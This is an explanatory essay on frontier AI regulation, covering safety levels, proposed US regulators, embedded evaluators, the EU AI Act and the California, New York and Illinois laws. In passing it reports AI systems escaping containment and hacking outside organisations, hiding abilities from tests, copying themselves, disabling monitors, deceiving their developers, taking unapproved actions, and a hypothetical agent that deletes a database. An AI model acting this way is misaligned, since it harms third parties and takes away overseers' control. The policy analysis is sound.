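In 2023 Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Its policy matched each level of dangerous ability with protections against theft and misuse. In May 2025 it applied the level 3 protections to its new model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons such as dangerous viruses.

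Other developers have similar systems under different names. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels." OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" thresholds. According to the software vendor Future AGI, a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, not just before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for loss of control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 developers' policies, which specify the capabilities that call for stronger protection.

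Each company still writes its own scale and decides where its models belong on it. Another company might place the same model at a lower level, whereas a tuberculosis sample is no safer in a different laboratory. Companies can also change their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Even with a shared scale, AI would be harder to sort than microbes. A microbiologist usually knows what is in a tube before opening it, but a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it. The developer may therefore have to choose safeguards before knowing which level applies. Unlike microbes, AI agents may also look for a way out of containment, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did before they attacked Hugging Face.

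### A federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the US government set the levels. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale and the safeguards each level requires within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

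The framework would also place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to their facilities and models. It compares these examiners with the Pentagon staff who work in weapons manufacturers' plants. They would deal only with national security and could not interfere in content moderation or business decisions. Developers of AI for high-risk military work would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and could face penalties for hiding them.

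The proposal models its scale on biosafety levels and on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Those categories depend largely on how much radioactive material could escape. Under the department's 1992 standard, for example, a facility entered the lowest category once it held 8.4 grams of plutonium-239, so an inspector could classify it with little more than an inventory and a table of thresholds.

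Nobody can measure loss of control directly. The agencies could test for abilities that might contribute to it, such as copying files to an outside server or disabling a monitor, but a model that recognizes the test may not show them. They could also measure how much freedom a developer gives its agents, which is easier to check but misses an agent that exceeds those limits. A rough shared scale would still be better than a dozen private ones, provided that officials treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution. The framework does not specify what should happen when test results are unclear.

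### Capital buffers for AI

Hazard levels apply to one model or site at a time, much as banking regulation before 2008 largely applied to one bank at a time. Many banks looked sound on their own but had made the same bets on house prices. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a similar gap in AI. For example, a way around one company's safeguards might also work against other companies' safeguards before any of them could react.

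Mehta's solution adapts Basel III, a set of international banking standards written after the crisis, to AI that companies use internally. Under Basel III, a bank with riskier assets must fund more of them with its shareholders' money. Under Mehta's plan, a riskier AI system would need stronger isolation, more testing and more independent audits. One of the measures of risk is "effective compute-at-risk":

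ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, on the same scale, compared with the most widely deployed model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and gives it an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.05. Its score is 4 × 10²⁵. If the company then connects the model to most of its internal software and the reach rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold, although the model is the same. The score has an advantage over a single approval before sale because it changes with how the model is deployed.

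The formula is less reliable for a sandboxed model, because a reach near zero makes the whole score near zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum reach for capable models, but if the sandbox leaks, the true reach may have been far above that minimum all along.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives less weight to testers with less access. A thousand hours by outsiders who can only send the model prompts would count as 200, or fewer if the testers are not fully independent.

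The comparison with banks has a limit. A bank can survive bad loans because shareholders' money absorbs the losses. Audits and testing hours make a failure less likely, but they cannot absorb the losses from one.

### FINRA and the search for an AI regulator

The most popular American proposal of 2026 was modeled on another part of finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. If a broker makes a retired customer trade constantly to generate commissions, FINRA can investigate, fine the broker and bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

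*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a self-regulatory organization as an industry-funded body with mandatory membership, overseen by a government agency that can direct or veto what it does. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas thinks self-regulatory organizations suit AI because they can write rules quickly and pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not let a federal agency do.

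Thomas first proposed a FINRA-like body for AI in April 2026. The idea gained support after the government blocked Anthropic's models in June and then restricted OpenAI's launch. Google published a plan for such a body that month, and on July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for one in a personal essay.

Under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Submission would be voluntary at first but later required for release in the United States.

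Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the SEC. According to the article, carried by Claims Journal, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who seldom agree, all praised Hassabis's ideas. The article also reports that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, led officials to work faster to give the industry clear rules, while David Sacks cited the model as evidence that America was "tying itself in knots" with government approvals.

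The plan then stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization had circulated inside the administration over the summer. In September, senators discussed a different approach that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

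That month SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' deadlines, which the White House published on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

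The companies will therefore have auditors but no body like FINRA to write their rules. An auditor may find that a company complies fully with its own standards even when those standards are weak.

### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Critics doubt that a body funded by AI companies could be independent. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the sellers of the bonds they rated. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, but the article warns that public governors may develop conflicts of interest over time.

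Thomas would let an independent governor join the board only with majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This should keep out cranks, but it also lets companies block critics. Funding is also a problem, because FINRA oversees thousands of firms, while an AI regulator would have only a handful of very rich members. Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power instead of the regulator's members, but Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

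Secrecy is less of a problem in finance than in AI. When FINRA catches a dishonest broker, it can protect other customers by publishing the details, but an AI examiner that finds a model can break into hospital networks may help attackers by doing the same. A body with early access to every company's models would also attract foreign spies. It could classify its findings, but then the public would have to take its word that a model was safe.

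Measurement may be the hardest problem. A FINRA examiner can compare a customer's account with a written rule, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment." A government regulator would face the same problem, so it is a reason to fund better tests rather than to reject FINRA's structure.

A private AI regulator would also face more specific constitutional objections. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) focuses on the requirement that the government keep the final say when private bodies help enforce federal law. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC reviewed the case. Blocking a model's release could cost a company far more than expulsion costs most brokers, so an AI body would need at least as much supervision.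 But more reviews and appeals would reduce the speed that made a private body attractive.

A 1934 securities law left stock exchanges to govern themselves, and the SEC's chairman described government as a shotgun kept "behind the door." In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges. Frazier proposes several small private bodies for AI, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. The health department, for example, might supervise tests for biological risks. This is sensible for biology and hacking, but no existing agency specializes in loss of control over AI. That risk would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which in Frazier's plan handles questions that don't fit any one field.

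Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. The independence from the president that Morgan considers unlawful is what attracts Thomas to a private board. The Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and Thomas hopes that a board the president could not remove would protect AI rules from politics. FINRA is still operating, so Morgan's objection has not prevailed, but Congress would be taking a risk if it built AI safety rules on a structure that courts might later strike down.

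### Examiners inside the companies

Some AI companies have agreed to let private evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

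Outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims (Brundage et al., 2026). Placing an evaluator in the developer's building helps, because the evaluator can see how engineers use a model months before its release and whether those engineers ignore a warning.

But bank examiners have powers that METR does not. The law entitles them to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its behavior. METR needs Anthropic's consent for both. METR can, however, publish its findings, while bank examiners normally have to keep theirs confidential. Its main power is therefore publicity, which redactions weaken, as they did in its October assessment of Anthropic's research.

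Even legal powers help little if officials hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists two separate gaps in legal powers, one in examining models and the other in stopping dangerous activity. A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would grant both powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and again before release, and that the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after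 18 months. If the recent pace continues, the length of tasks that AI agents can finish will have grown 32-fold by then.

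## Laws written for frontier models

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, but the EU and three American states already have laws that regulate models rather than the products built on them. In the EU, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from January 1, 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

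The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended version has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Illinois then adopted the same definitions.

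| Question | EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What object? | Models with "systemic risk," presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| What event? | Notice once the provider knows a model will qualify; most duties on placing it on the market | Training the model, with a public report on deployment | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in New York |
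| Who bears the duty? | The provider | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| What harm? | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | As in California | As in California |
| When does control apply? | Before release and afterward | All the time, under the developer's own framework | As in California | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 |
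| What can the authority do? | Demand information, test the model, fine the provider, restrict or recall the model | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million; write rules | Sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Thresholds

A statute needs a more precise definition than "one of the most capable models of its time." All four laws go by the computing power used in training, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together. A model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, but another 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model.

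Computing power is a rough guide to a model's ability, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train good models with less of it. The EU can respond faster than California because the European Commission may change its threshold without new legislation and may designate a model below it. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it considers whether to designate a model that runs agents. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

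The states' revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only these companies have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use. This could exempt a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model, keeps it in-house and sells nothing. The start-up would still have to report incidents, but not the risks from internal use, even though it uses the model only internally.

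### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on the scale in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
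- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user."

A "critical safety incident," which the developer must report, can take four forms:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury.
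2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. "Loss of control" of the model that kills or physically injures somebody.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk."

SB 53 never defines loss of control, so a company's lawyers will have some say in what it covers. The injury requirement is a more serious gap. Suppose an agent copies itself to an outside server and deletes $100 million worth of a stranger's data, but hurts nobody. The first and third definitions don't apply because they require injury, and the damage is too small for the second. The developer has to report the event only if the agent also deceived it in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Unlike nuclear plants, which have to report near misses, AI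 developers can keep most of theirs private under SB 53.

Each text deals with loss of control and internal use in a different place.

| Text | Loss of control | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Preamble only, as "unintended issues of control" | The preamble excludes most models that serve "purely internal processes" |
| EU code of practice | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | Assessment starts during development, so it can cover use before release |
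| SB 53 | Finding (j) in section 1, and both definitions in section 22757.11 | Section 22757.12: the framework (items 4 and 10) and regular summaries to the state |
| RAISE Act | The same two definitions | The same framework items and summaries |
| SB 315 | The same two definitions, in section 5 | Section 10: the same framework items and summaries |

The state laws impose two duties on developers concerning internal use. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally," and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of such risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer picks that schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it, according to IRMI,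 a publisher for the insurance industry. California's duty goes further than anything in the AI Act's articles, but the summary will contain little if the company does little assessment.

### The code of practice, step by step

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document whose safety and security chapter applies only to these models. A developer that follows the code goes through roughly these steps.

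1. *Notification.* The developer tells the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. This step comes from the Act, so it applies to companies that haven't signed the code too.
2. *Framework.* Within four weeks of the notice, the developer finishes a document that says when it will test its models, what levels of risk it recognizes, what safeguards each level calls for, and who is responsible.
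3. *Risk identification.* The developer must consider four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for others that its model might pose.
4. *Analysis and decision.* It tests the model, usually with help from independent evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.
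5. *Model report.* By the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary.
6. *Incident reports.* After release, the deadline depends on the harm. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

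The code treats a model stealing its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, which makes it much stricter on this point than the American laws. It also covers agents in more detail than the Act does. The Commission lists passages under which developers should consider a model's autonomous capabilities, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act covers relatively little.

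The fourth step depends most on the developer's judgment. The code requires each company to define and explain levels of risk, but these can differ between companies. The company also decides how large a safety margin to leave, and may do without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but only case by case, because the code sets no common limit.

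Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

### Parts from older laws

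Although these laws regulate the model itself, lawmakers took many of their procedures from earlier rules. New York and Illinois set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as the GDPR's deadline for data breaches. New York's Department of Financial Services has also used that deadline since 2017 for cyber incidents at banks and insurers, and the state has put its new AI office inside that department. California allows 15 days. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

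A deadline like this suits data breaches because a company can usually tell fairly soon whether somebody has taken its customer records. But it may take weeks to establish that a model has deceived its developer. New York and Illinois therefore count the deadline from when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is sensible, but it rewards companies that are slow to put the facts together.

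The Department of Financial Services seems to have influenced the RAISE Act in other ways. Large developers must file an ownership statement which, if the company is privately held, names anyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. They must also share the cost of their supervision, as banks and insurers do. Ownership information is quite useful for assessing an insurer but less useful for assessing a model.

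Illinois borrowed its AI audit rules from accounting. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. It also uses an accounting phrase, requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards." Accountants developed such standards over a century of debate, but AI auditors have nothing comparable, so the first ones will largely have to write their own. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies a second model in the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

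The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. As under the White House accord, a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which lets a company sell shares in a bad business if it describes the business honestly. All three states likewise forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. But only the attorney general can enforce these laws, while securities law also lets cheated investors sue.

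The whistleblower rules in SB 53 come from employment and company law. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made listed companies set up anonymous channels for complaints about their accounts, and SB 53 requires large developers to have a similar channel for reports about catastrophic risks. If a worker shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. California's general whistleblower law already had that rule in nearly the same words.

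The new protection covers workers who report a danger even if it breaks no law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the older law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act has no whistleblower protection and omits the outside audits that earlier drafts included.

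Sponsors still defend these laws by comparing AI with ordinary products. At the signing of the Illinois law in July, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* quotes the New York senator Andrew Gounardes asking colleagues whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt. The bill before them in June 2025 contained something like a seatbelt rule, because it banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act instead requires developers to describe the safeguards they have chosen.

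### California's first year

According to SB 53, the major AI companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law's main change for these companies is that a large developer in California can now be fined for breaking its own commitments. It may still weaken those commitments if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

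Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers have reported. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first summary, with anonymized and combined figures, is due from January 1, 2027. The first summaries from New York and Illinois are due in 2028 and 2029, respectively.

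The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and letting officials verify it. The study calls the law a "critical first step" but says California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

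California has so far relied more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. SB 53 requires no audits and gives officials no routine right to test models or enter laboratories. A company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though it must keep the full versions for five years. The study treats even basic design choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

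One of the study's authors has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the office that receives California's incident reports. These moves suggest that there are few independent experts, though they don't discredit the study.

### Enforcement in Brussels since August

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, its AI Office held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official who said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even for a mandatory summary of their training data.

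Since August 2, the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it still prefers dialogue and may use these powers where dialogue is not enough.

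The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

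The following month, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models still in testing.

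As far as is publicly known, the office has only asked for information. That is normal four months into a new power, especially as the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before imposing a fine. But the AI Office also has few staff. Soares reports that it had 145 in July, with 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, whom Soares interviewed, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and with so few staff it has little alternative.

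### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics of the state laws object that disclosure does not stop a dangerous release. Under SB 53, a developer could publicly report that its new model is good at helping people make weapons and release it the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down.

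California's penalties are also small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only companies with revenue above $500 million can be fined for breaking their frameworks, so each fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a company with revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion for one violation. It can also order a model off the market, but that won't help much if somebody has already copied the model.

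Supporters reply that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write stricter rules and will learn from disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. This argument has some merit. Drug regulation produced knowledge in the same way, and two years of incident reports should help officials write a better licensing law.

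The reply would be more convincing if the laws collected the right evidence. SB 53 mostly leaves out incidents in which a model escaped its limits but nobody was hurt, and those are probably the most informative. Lawmakers also haven't waited for the evidence. The Illinois legislature approved mandatory audits in May 2026, at least seven months before California was due to publish its first incident figures. Those figures will cover a handful of companies without naming them. A low number could mean that little went wrong, or that most of what did fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

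## Autonomous agents: where the borrowed categories fail

An AI agent can do serious harm that falls far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the American frontier laws. Suppose a small software company builds a general office assistant on another developer's model and sells it across the EU. An online bookshop subscribes, connects the assistant to the shop's email, payment account and code, and tells it to cut the shop's computing bill. The assistant finds a company whose own agent moves websites to cheaper servers. The two agents agree on a price of €900 by email, and the assistant pays and sends an administrator's password. The second agent moves the website and deletes an old database that it wrongly assumes is unused.

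The database held two months of advance orders for a small publisher's books, with the customers' names and addresses. The bookshop had no backup, and the publisher lost €40,000 in sales. Nobody misused either agent, and the owners never lost control, since they could have switched the agents off at any time. It was an ordinary business accident, except that no person made any of the decisions that led to it.

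### Four categories and one deleted database

Product safety law covers the assistant because it is an AI system on sale in the EU, but the duties it imposes have little to do with moving a website. The maker has consistently ruled out hiring, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses, so under the Commission's draft guidelines the assistant is not high-risk. The maker's main duty under the AI Act is then to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. If the bookshop used the assistant to rank job applicants anyway, the bookshop would become the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original maker must now help such a customer with documents and testing, unless it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system in this way. This maker did specify that, so it would not have to help the bookshop.

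Other EU product laws don't fill the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the general law on consumer product safety probably excludes software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, does cover such software, though perhaps not a service that customers use through a browser. But that law is about cybersecurity, and the bookshop case didn't involve an attack. For harm that an agent causes in normal operation, the paper finds "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills," meaning that no law requires anyone to prevent the harm.

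The new Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred, but only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so the publisher gets nothing. Nannini and colleagues are too optimistic about the directive. They expect an agent's maker to be strictly liable if the agent's out-of-date figures lead a client to sell investments at a loss, but according to the directive's preamble, purely economic loss does not trigger liability.

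Data protection law applies because the database contained names and addresses, so the first task is to identify the controller. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues describe as the first from an EU authority to focus on how agents work and not just on their output. Under this guidance, the organization that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible, even when the agent acts autonomously. The Dutch authority took a similar view the same month. The bookshop is therefore the controller, even if its owner had never heard of the migration company.

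The migration company was arguably either a processor or a controller. If it handled the data on the bookshop's behalf, it was a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract with specific terms that two agents negotiating a price probably didn't include. But a processor that decides for itself what to do with the data counts as a controller, and nobody told the second agent to delete anything.

The Spanish guidance also includes a practical test from computer security, the "rule of 2." Without human oversight, an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive data, and act on its own in ways that affect people. The bookshop's assistant could do all three, since it read emails from strangers, had access to customer records and could spend money. If the shop had followed the rule, someone would have had to approve sending the password.

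Still, the GDPR protects the customers, not the publisher's sales, and it would not have applied if the database had held only stock figures. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a startup's agent revealed confidential details of a possible acquisition to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Such secrets can be very valuable without containing any personal data.

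Platform law is the least useful of the four. The website where the assistant found the migration company might be a hosting service, but a host's liability depends on illegal content, and the company's advertisement was lawful. If the assistant recommended the company to the bookshop's owner, a court might have to consider whether the assistant was more like a search engine or an author. But the publisher lost €40,000 because of a password and a delete command, which platform law does not cover.

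Medicines law would have required somebody to approve the assistant before sale. Something close to this already exists for agents with a medical purpose. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that counts as a medical device because it reads patients' notes and suggests a ranked list of diagnoses. An office assistant has no comparable purpose for a regulator to assess, and it would be very hard to test. An agent with *k* tools can use them in *kⁿ* different sequences over a task of *n* steps. The bookshop's assistant had three tools, so a task of 20 steps allows 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Hiring the second agent in effect added a fourth tool, which raises the figure to about 1.1 trillion. The formula overstates the problem because most of these sequences are pointless, but it also understates it by treating every possible email as the same step.

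### What accuracy means at a vending machine

If the assistant had been high-risk, its maker would have had to make it appropriately accurate and robust, and ensure that it performed consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these measures suit systems with a known right answer, such as software that recognizes objects in labeled pictures. They contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where officials have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. Measuring consistency doesn't help much, because in practice it usually means checking whether the accuracy score stays the same over time.

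Anthropic's vending machine trial shows the difficulty. The first version of the agent did many individual jobs competently, but it lost money over the month because employees kept talking it into steep discounts and it didn't notice that they were exploiting it. It would have scored well on a test of whether it could find a supplier or add up an invoice. Its profit would have been a better measure, but was only known at the end of the month.

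For the second trial, Anthropic improved the model and added another agent as "CEO." Gardhouse and colleagues report that the system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, although the headline of the article they cite reads "hundreds." Either way, the same system succeeded in Anthropic's offices and failed at the newspaper's, so a single score awarded before sale would have misled one set of customers. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the researchers could not have foreseen how customers would derail the agent, which is a little generous because Anthropic's staff had already shown that the first version was easy to exploit.

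Robustness is more relevant, since it concerns whether a system keeps working as conditions change. But the AI Act describes it mainly in terms of technical faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. There was no such fault at the *Journal*. Similarly, researchers found that adaptive pricing software at German gas stations had raised margins at drivers' expense. The programs had apparently learned not to undercut one another, though each may have worked exactly as its maker intended.

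The Act's requirement for continuous risk management is more promising, because it applies for as long as the system is in use. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving customers information. The maker of the bookshop's assistant could argue that it could not redesign another company's agent.

Human oversight is a further problem. A high-risk system must have a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state," but once the second agent had deleted the database, there was no safe state to return to. Deployers must follow a high-risk system's instructions, which must describe its oversight measures. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they complain that providers must design these measures but the businesses using the system need not put them into practice. Still, a bookshop with four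 employees may have nobody who can tell a sensible server command from a disastrous one.

### An agent that changes after the sale

The AI Act regulates a model or system as a distinct thing whose risks can be identified in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach "artifact-centric" and consider it the Act's basic mistake about agents, whose risks depend on the tools and permissions they receive. With permission only to read email, the bookshop's assistant could not have hired anybody. Without changing its code, the owner made it much more dangerous by connecting a payment account and an administrator's password.

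Under EU product law, a product may need a new assessment if, after its sale, somebody makes a "substantial modification" that was not foreseen in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues apply this rule to three kinds of change.

- An agent picks a different tool from a list that its maker has already tested. This is expected behavior and needs no new assessment.
- The agent continues to train on its customers' data. This may be a substantial modification if the maker did not plan and test for it.
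- The agent's behavior drifts. Suppose the bookshop's assistant remembers that the owner has approved every purchase under €1,000, and after three months it stops asking.

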